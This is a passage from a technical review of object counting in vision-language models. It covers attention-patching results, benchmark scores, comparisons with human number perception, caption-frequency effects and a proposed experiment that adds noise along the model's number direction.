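Haputhanthri and colleagues found that Molmo-7B, a VLM trained to point, attends to one object at a time as it writes coordinates, most clearly in layer 19, although nobody trained it to attend this way. To test whether this attention controls the pointing, they substituted the attention pattern from a later object while the model was writing the coordinates of an earlier one. The model pointed to the later object and continued from there, skipping the objects in between. When they substituted the pattern from an earlier object instead, the model went on to the objects it had not yet reached rather than starting over.

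The researchers describe this as a record of the objects already counted, but it behaves more like a bookmark, because the model doesn't return to objects it has skipped. A counter that tracked only its current place would often skip objects and rarely count one twice. The marks in the study by Jia and colleagues show the same imbalance, though in different models.

Haputhanthri and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL on pictures of up to 10 objects and tested it on pictures of 11 to 15. A version that answered directly fell to 0% accuracy on the larger sets, while one that pointed to the objects first generalised well. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reports that pointing raised accuracy by about six percentage points on pictures edited to contradict familiar counts, but that models trained to point did so only about half the time unless forced to.

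### Newer models

The latest models score high on easy pictures. Roboflow's *Object Counting Benchmark* (2026), last updated on 19 November, reports 92.8% for Claude Fable 5.2 with high reasoning effort. At low effort, Gemini 4 Neon scored 92.3%, Gemini 4 Carbon 90.1% and GPT-6.2 Sol 88.3%. The scores move in steps of about 1.35 points, which would fit a test of only 74 pictures, so the differences amount to a few pictures. Roboflow gives no results by set size, and nobody seems to have published counting ranges for these models with reasoning switched off.

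People who count carefully are still much more accurate than models when it is unclear what counts as one object. *PhysCount* (Lu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 models and five people on photographs with mirrors and glass, in which one cat may appear twice. When the task was to count every visible appearance, people were off by 0.04 on average, Gemini 3.7 Flash by 2.7 and GPT-6 Astra by 3.0. People answered all the questions about a scene correctly 96% of the time, compared with 13% for the best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash.

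Newer models also fail at cardinality. In *From Seeing to Reporting*, Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) had models list the type and position of every shape in 50 crowded scenes, which averaged 164 shapes each, and then state how many there were of each of five types. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote a perfect list for 39 scenes but stated wrong counts for all 39. GPT-6.1 wrote 20 perfect lists and stated wrong counts for 19 of them. The length of the list was off by less than 0.05 shapes on average for both models, while the stated totals were off by about 8 for GPT-6.1 and 10 for Sonnet 5.5.

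These models had matched one entry to each object almost perfectly, but the entries were types and positions rather than successive numbers, so the models had no last number word to repeat as the total. They also had to keep five tallies at once. In photographs with a single kind of object, the stated totals were about as accurate as the lists.

Reasoning also matters for making the list. Gemini 3.8 produced defective lists for 90% of the crowded scenes at its lowest reasoning setting and 12% at its default setting. The defective lists at the lowest setting often left out the type of shape.

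On aerial photographs and document pages, GPT-6.1 and Sonnet 5.5 listed only 68% to 88% of the objects, so the errors were again mainly omissions, which counting the list entries could not fix. *Neurosymbolic disaster assessment from satellite imagery* (2026) compared prompts for Claude Opus 5.5 on pictures taken before and after disasters and found that asking directly for the count gave a smaller error than asking for a list first.

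## Where the comparison with people and animals breaks down

Most claims in the earlier sections about processes inside the model rest on patterns in its answers. In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) object to similar reasoning in vision science, where many researchers regard image-classifying networks as models of human sight because the networks predict human errors and brain recordings well. A digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock even though the two work differently.

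### One curve, several mechanisms

Bowers and colleagues describe an experiment in which this kind of mistake would have been easy to make. The experimenters added a patch of pixels to each training photo, whose position indicated the photo's category, and a network learned to classify the photos by the patch. With some placements of the patch, the network's activations resembled recordings from macaque visual cortex as closely as those of a network trained on ordinary photos did.

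A network can also develop a nearly logarithmic number scale without having number words or ever having to judge a quantity. *Computer Vision Modeling of the Development of Geometric and Numerical Concepts* tested ResNet-50, a network trained only to classify photographs, on pictures of one to nine items. By the end of training, its vectors for two pictures were less similar the further apart the numbers were (a correlation of about 0.80 in absolute value) and somewhat more similar when both numbers were large (0.32). If similarity fell in proportion to distance on a perfectly logarithmic scale, the two correlations for these 36 pairs of numbers would be 0.85 and 0.42, so the network came close to such a scale. The paper calls the second effect weak because it takes a human-like value to be close to 1. Even untrained networks can contain number-tuned units, so finding a logarithmic scale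 in a VLM's vision encoder doesn't show that the model uses it to answer.

The human evidence can also be explained in more than one way. People are slower to say which of two numerals is larger when the numbers are close together and when both are large. Psychologists usually explain both effects by a single noisy representation of magnitude that follows Weber's law. *Different sources of the numerical comparison size effect* (Krajcsi and Kojouharova, 2026) describes a rival account with two separate causes. In this account, people are faster with small numbers because they see them more often, and faster with distant pairs because they associate one number with "large" and the other with "small". Together, the two effects look much like a ratio effect. Earlier experiments distinguished between the accounts by teaching people new number symbols and varying how often each appeared. The advantage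 for small numbers changed with the frequencies, while the effect of distance mostly did not.

Models' counting errors can also need a different kind of explanation from those of people and animals. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) use David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses and the physical parts that carry it out. They interpret the drop in VLMs' counting accuracy after about five objects as evidence that the models' procedure handles objects in parallel and that the objects interfere with each other. But they explain a different counting failure by the problem that language models learn to solve, which is predicting text. GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when there were 30 and 17% when there were 29, presumably because "30" is more common in text. Small numbers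 are also more common, so the drop after five could have the same explanation.

Bowers and colleagues recommend experiments that change one thing at a time and that a wrong theory would probably fail. The linear and logarithmic codes predict nearly the same accuracy, but people's response times can distinguish them. *The Approximate Number System Acuity Redefined* argues that the linear code fails once a model has to fit both accuracy and response times. VLMs have no comparable response times, so an experimenter has to find another measurement for which the two codes predict different results.

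### How often each number comes up

Large numbers are rare in the captions that VLMs learn from. *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023) searched LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, for captions with a spelled-out number that matched the number of objects an automatic detector found. The search returned over 158,000 images for "two" and about 100 for "ten", a ratio of roughly 1,600 to one. If frequency fell with the square of the number, as it roughly does for number words in books, the ratio would be 25 to one. Some of the difference may come from the detector, which has more chances to miss an object in a picture of ten. But caption writers also tend to use "a group of" or "many" instead of a number when there are more than six objects.

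Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* that captions seldom give counts because writing "six cats" means counting the cats, and readers seldom care about the exact number. They found number words in 8.8% of the captions in LAION-2B, a large collection of captioned images, but estimate that only 1.7% of captions give a true count of something visible. When people captioned the same 100 photographs, 23% of captions included a count under general instructions, compared with 43% when the instructions asked for counts.

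Such data can make a model less accurate on larger sets even if it sees them just as clearly. *Seeing past words* (2020) hid the number in sentences about pictures and had an early model, LXMERT, fill it in. On the harder pictures, 51% of its wrong answers were "two", 12% "three", 5% "four" and 1% "five". Suppose a model recognises the number in 40% of pictures, whatever the number is, and otherwise guesses in these proportions. It will be right 71% of the time for two objects, 47% for three, 43% for four and 41% for five. Its accuracy falls steeply and then levels off, although it recognises each number equally well. An experimenter can detect this bias by checking how often the model says "two" when there are not two objects.

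Few studies have varied the training data to measure its effect. Kamath and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-13B further on two sets of about 26,000 examples. Counting made up 6.9% of the first set and 39% of the second, which included 1,000 counting examples for each number from two to ten. Accuracy on pictures of two to ten objects was 49.8% before the extra training, 50.7% after the first set and 54.4% after the second. The model got about 19 more of the 507 test pictures right after the second set than after the first. This suggests that counting data helps a little, but an overall score can't show whether the curve changed shape. *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* made the numbers from two to six equally common in its counting examples, and accuracy improved. But the training also penalised the model for preferring a caption with the wrong number, so the improvement can't be attributed to frequency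 alone.

The Go-board model in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* gives clearer evidence that training can set a limit. It was trained on boards with up to 49 stones and failed completely on boards with 50 or more. Because the limit matches the training range, it is no reason to infer that the architecture has 49 slots for objects, but an experimenter who didn't know the range might have considered that explanation.

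People's experience of number words is skewed too. *The compositional nature of number concepts* measured how often books in six languages use each number up to 99, and the frequencies in any two languages correlated at 0.97 or more. Estimating how often people see each number of objects is much harder. Krajcsi and Kojouharova cite one analysis of images that found a distribution similar to that of number words, but note that it may not represent what people see in everyday life. The skew may also contribute to the human signatures. Cheyette and colleagues theorize that people are exact with small sets partly because small numbers are common.

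A VLM may also resemble people because it learned from their writing. *The compositional nature of number concepts* reviews earlier work that concluded that Weber's law helps determine which number words people use. If people avoid exact numbers above six in captions because counting takes effort, a VLM trained on those captions could show a similar limit. The resemblance would be real, but it would be weak evidence of how the VLM processes an image.

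Some pairs of numbers could help separate the effects of frequency and noise. In all six languages, 24 is more common than 26, and 36 is more common than 34. If accuracy depends on frequency, a VLM should do better with 36 dots than with 34. If it depends on noise that follows Weber's law, with a Weber fraction of 0.05, accuracy should be about one percentage point lower with 36 dots than with 34. The dots would have to be in random positions, since 36 dots can form a six-by-six square and 34 can't.

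### Picture size and wording

A VLM may also fail because of how the experimenter presented the task. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology between what a system knows and what it manages to show. Poor motor control, for example, hides what babies know about gravity. They drop their toys as if they knew nothing about it, but they look longer at an object that floats without support.

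Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons fairer: giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, and adapting the task to each. For example, tiny changes to a picture can fool a network even though the picture looks normal to people. When researchers put a model of the human retina in front of the networks, the changes needed to fool them became visible, and people who saw the pictures briefly were fooled too. So some of the original difference came from the eye and the screen.

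The size of a picture in pixels constrains how many dots a model can count. In Qwen3-VL, each visual token represents a square 32 pixels wide. If dots are 12 pixels across with 12-pixel gaps, their centres are 24 pixels apart, and each token covers 1.8 dots on average. Doubling the picture's width and height reduces this to 0.44 dots per token. To a person, the enlarged picture would look like the original seen from closer up. If the model can count many more dots accurately in the enlarged picture, its original limit was at least partly due to token size.

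Enlarging the picture also quadruples the number of tokens, which could affect attention. A control would keep the dots at their original size and add a blank border to match the enlarged picture's token count. If the model counts better with the enlarged dots but not with the border, the added detail matters. The experimenter also has to check that no software shrinks the picture before the model receives it.

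The form of the answer also affects accuracy. Kamath and colleagues found that every generative VLM they tested counted better when it wrote a number within a stated range than when it chose from a list of captions. In Fu and colleagues' test, by contrast, the twelve answer options made large sets easier because neighbouring options were far apart. Ku and colleagues warn that a failure may reflect the phrasing of the question instead of a missing ability. An experimenter who tries several wordings should choose one using one set of pictures and measure accuracy on another, because otherwise chance will inflate the best score.

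People's precision also depends on the range of possible numbers. In *Endogenous precision of the number sense*, 36 people saw clouds of dots for half a second and estimated how many there were. For clouds of 60 dots, the standard deviation of their estimates was 4.2 when the possible numbers ran from 50 to 70, 6.8 when they ran from 40 to 80, and 8.4 when they ran from 30 to 90. Because people's estimation noise changes with the range, comparing it with a VLM's requires that both judge numbers from the same range, with the same information about that range.

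*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of a related bias, scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. If a VLM has to answer at once and says "55" for 60 dots, its error is of an ordinary size for a human, and comparing it with a person who had time to count would be unfair.

These allowances have to stop somewhere, or no failure could count against a model. Firestone's example is Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee raised by people who taught him sign language because chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for speech. Nim learned words and short phrases but not grammar, which made it more reasonable to conclude that chimpanzees lack the ability. Similarly, if a VLM's limit stays at the same number when the experimenter changes the picture size, dot size, wording and answer format, it becomes reasonable to look for the cause in how the model represents quantity.

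### Differences between models

People share one kind of visual system, but VLMs differ in architecture, size and training, and there is no single number at which they all stop being able to count. On Kamath and colleagues' pictures of two to ten objects, generative models scored from 47% (LLaVA-1.5-7B) to 92% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), and the counting ranges that Jia and colleagues measured ran from 3 to 150. *VisNumBench* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models with about 1,900 questions on visual quantities. All scored well below human level, and larger models were only modestly better.

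Averaging over models can produce a pattern that no single model shows. Suppose five models are perfect up to 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 objects respectively, and always wrong above that. Their average accuracy falls by 20 percentage points every three objects, which looks like a gradual loss of precision, although each model has a sharp limit. The averages that Fu and colleagues report for their four stronger models could hide such differences.

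People vary too, but the differences are more orderly. *Dynamic computational phenotyping of human cognition* measured people's Weber fractions repeatedly and found a median intraclass correlation of 0.81. This is the share of the variation that comes from lasting differences between people. A person's Weber fraction is therefore fairly stable, although practice improves it. People may also use different codes. *Endogenous precision of the number sense* cites a similar experiment in which a linear code fitted about a third of people, while a logarithmic code fitted most.

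The solution is to make claims about a particular model under stated conditions, so that differences between models become useful evidence. LLaVA-1.5-13B scored only 1.6 percentage points higher than the 7B version, while Molmo 7B-D, which is no larger than the smaller LLaVA, scored 84%. Size therefore can't explain Molmo's advantage. Its training captions contained nearly three times as many true counts as LLaVA's, but Molmo also learned to point at objects, so there are at least two possible explanations. Kamath and colleagues' two versions of LLaVA-1.5-13B are a better comparison because they had the same starting point and the same amount of further training.

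Replies to Bowers and colleagues differed on what variety among networks means. Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language*, argue that researchers can use networks to express many hypotheses, so the failure of one network doesn't count against all of them. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) see the networks' large capacity as an advantage, since a single framework could cover many psychological findings. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, are more worried, because networks' strategies have become less human-like as the networks have grown larger and more accurate.

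Research on counting in VLMs mostly tests whether methods developed for people can explain networks, while that dispute is about using networks to explain people. A VLM doesn't have to resemble a person for the methods to be useful. For example, errors that grow with the square of the number would violate Weber's law but fit the account of selective attention.

### The case for using signatures

Psychophysics gives an experimenter pictures that differ in known ways, along with decades of experience with what can go wrong. Psychologists know that area and density can be used as cues in place of number, that people count if they have time, and that the range of numbers affects precision. Most of the criticisms earlier in this report apply this knowledge to VLMs. A benchmark score alone would give little reason to suspect any of these problems.

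The theories also make numerical predictions. Once an experimenter has measured a model's Weber fraction in a comparison task, proportional noise predicts how accurately the model will name any number of dots, with no further adjustment. It also predicts equal accuracy in Revkin's two tasks and no change when the dots get larger. Another mechanism might match one of these predictions by chance, but is much less likely to match all of them. If the predictions fail, the pattern of failures suggests what to investigate next. For example, an effect of dot size would suggest that the model uses area.

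Behavioural signatures are most useful for ruling out mechanisms and choosing interventions. They can't identify the mechanism on their own, because two codes may predict the same behaviour on every display.

### Adding noise to the count

An experimenter could distinguish such codes by adding noise only along the direction that represents number, which would be a more precise version of the noise test suggested earlier for Qwen2.5-VL's routing heads. None of the studies in this report has run this test.

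The experimenter would first find the direction along which the model's activations change with the number of dots. Next, the experimenter would add a random amount of that direction to the activations and record the answer, repeating this perhaps 200 times for each picture. The typical size of the added noise would be the same for every number of dots. For small amounts of noise,

spread of answers ≈ added noise / distance between neighbouring numbers on the internal scale

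On a logarithmic scale, the distance between neighbouring numbers is about 1/n, so noise of 0.15 gives a spread of 0.15 × n, which is 0.6 at four dots and 6 at forty. On a linear scale, neighbouring numbers are always one unit apart, so noise of 0.6 gives a spread of 0.6 at both. The experimenter can adjust the noise until the spread at four dots is 0.6 without knowing the model's internal units.

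| Internal scale | Spread at 4 | Spread at 10 | Spread at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Logarithmic | 0.6 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Selective attention (576 patches, 100 times the weight on objects) | 0.6 | 1.6 | 13 |

The logarithmic scale and selective attention are almost indistinguishable at ten dots, so the test also needs larger sets. Rounding to whole numbers would raise a spread of 0.6 to about 0.67. With 200 repetitions, chance would change each estimate of the spread by only about 5%.

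This test can distinguish a linear code with proportional noise from a logarithmic code with constant noise because the experimenter controls the noise. If the model always writes its highest-scoring token, any spread in its answers to the same picture must come from the added noise.

The direction has to represent number, so the pictures used to find it should vary area and density independently of number. Adding equally strong noise in random directions would show whether the answers are sensitive to this direction in particular. The noise also has to be added where it can affect the answer. In Qwen2.5-VL, patching results suggest adding it to the image tokens before about layer 15, or to the last token of the prompt around layer 23.

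An experimenter who adds noise to the image tokens should add the same random amount to each one. If each object got a separate amount, a model that adds up the objects would also add up more noise for larger sets, and the spread would rise from 0.6 at four dots to 1.9 at forty even on a linear scale.

The test could also mislead if the model's number scale is curved. Zhang found that the direction that changes the count in one attention head differs from one count to another. Noise along the direction measured at four dots might therefore barely affect the answer at forty, which would make a logarithmic scale look more linear. To avoid this, the experimenter could measure the direction separately around each number and add equally strong noise along it. The experimenter should also check that activations aren't generally larger for forty dots than for four, because models rescale their activations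 between steps and the same noise would then have less effect at forty.

The way the model answers can also cause problems. If it keeps answering "25", the noise may have no visible effect until it is strong enough to change the answer to another number the model often gives. The experimenter could instead average all the possible numbers, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If the model writes "40" one digit at a time, the added noise has to stay the same for both digits. The experimenter must also turn off hidden reasoning, or the model could count again after the noise is added.

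Few models can, without reasoning, give the exact number when shown forty dots, but the test only requires their answers to rise steadily with the number of dots. If the average answer rises by half a unit for each added dot, the spread of answers will also be halved, and the experimenter can correct for this. Sets of 3, 6 and 12 dots would be enough for weaker models.

The experimenter could then test whether this scale explains the model's ordinary errors. Different pictures of 20 dots produce slightly different activations. Suppose the scale is logarithmic and these activations scatter by 0.1 along it, which should make the answers scatter by about 2 dots. If the answers scatter by 2 dots without added noise, variation along the scale is enough to explain the errors. If they scatter by 6, it explains only a ninth of the variance, and most of the error must come from elsewhere, such as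 the readout.
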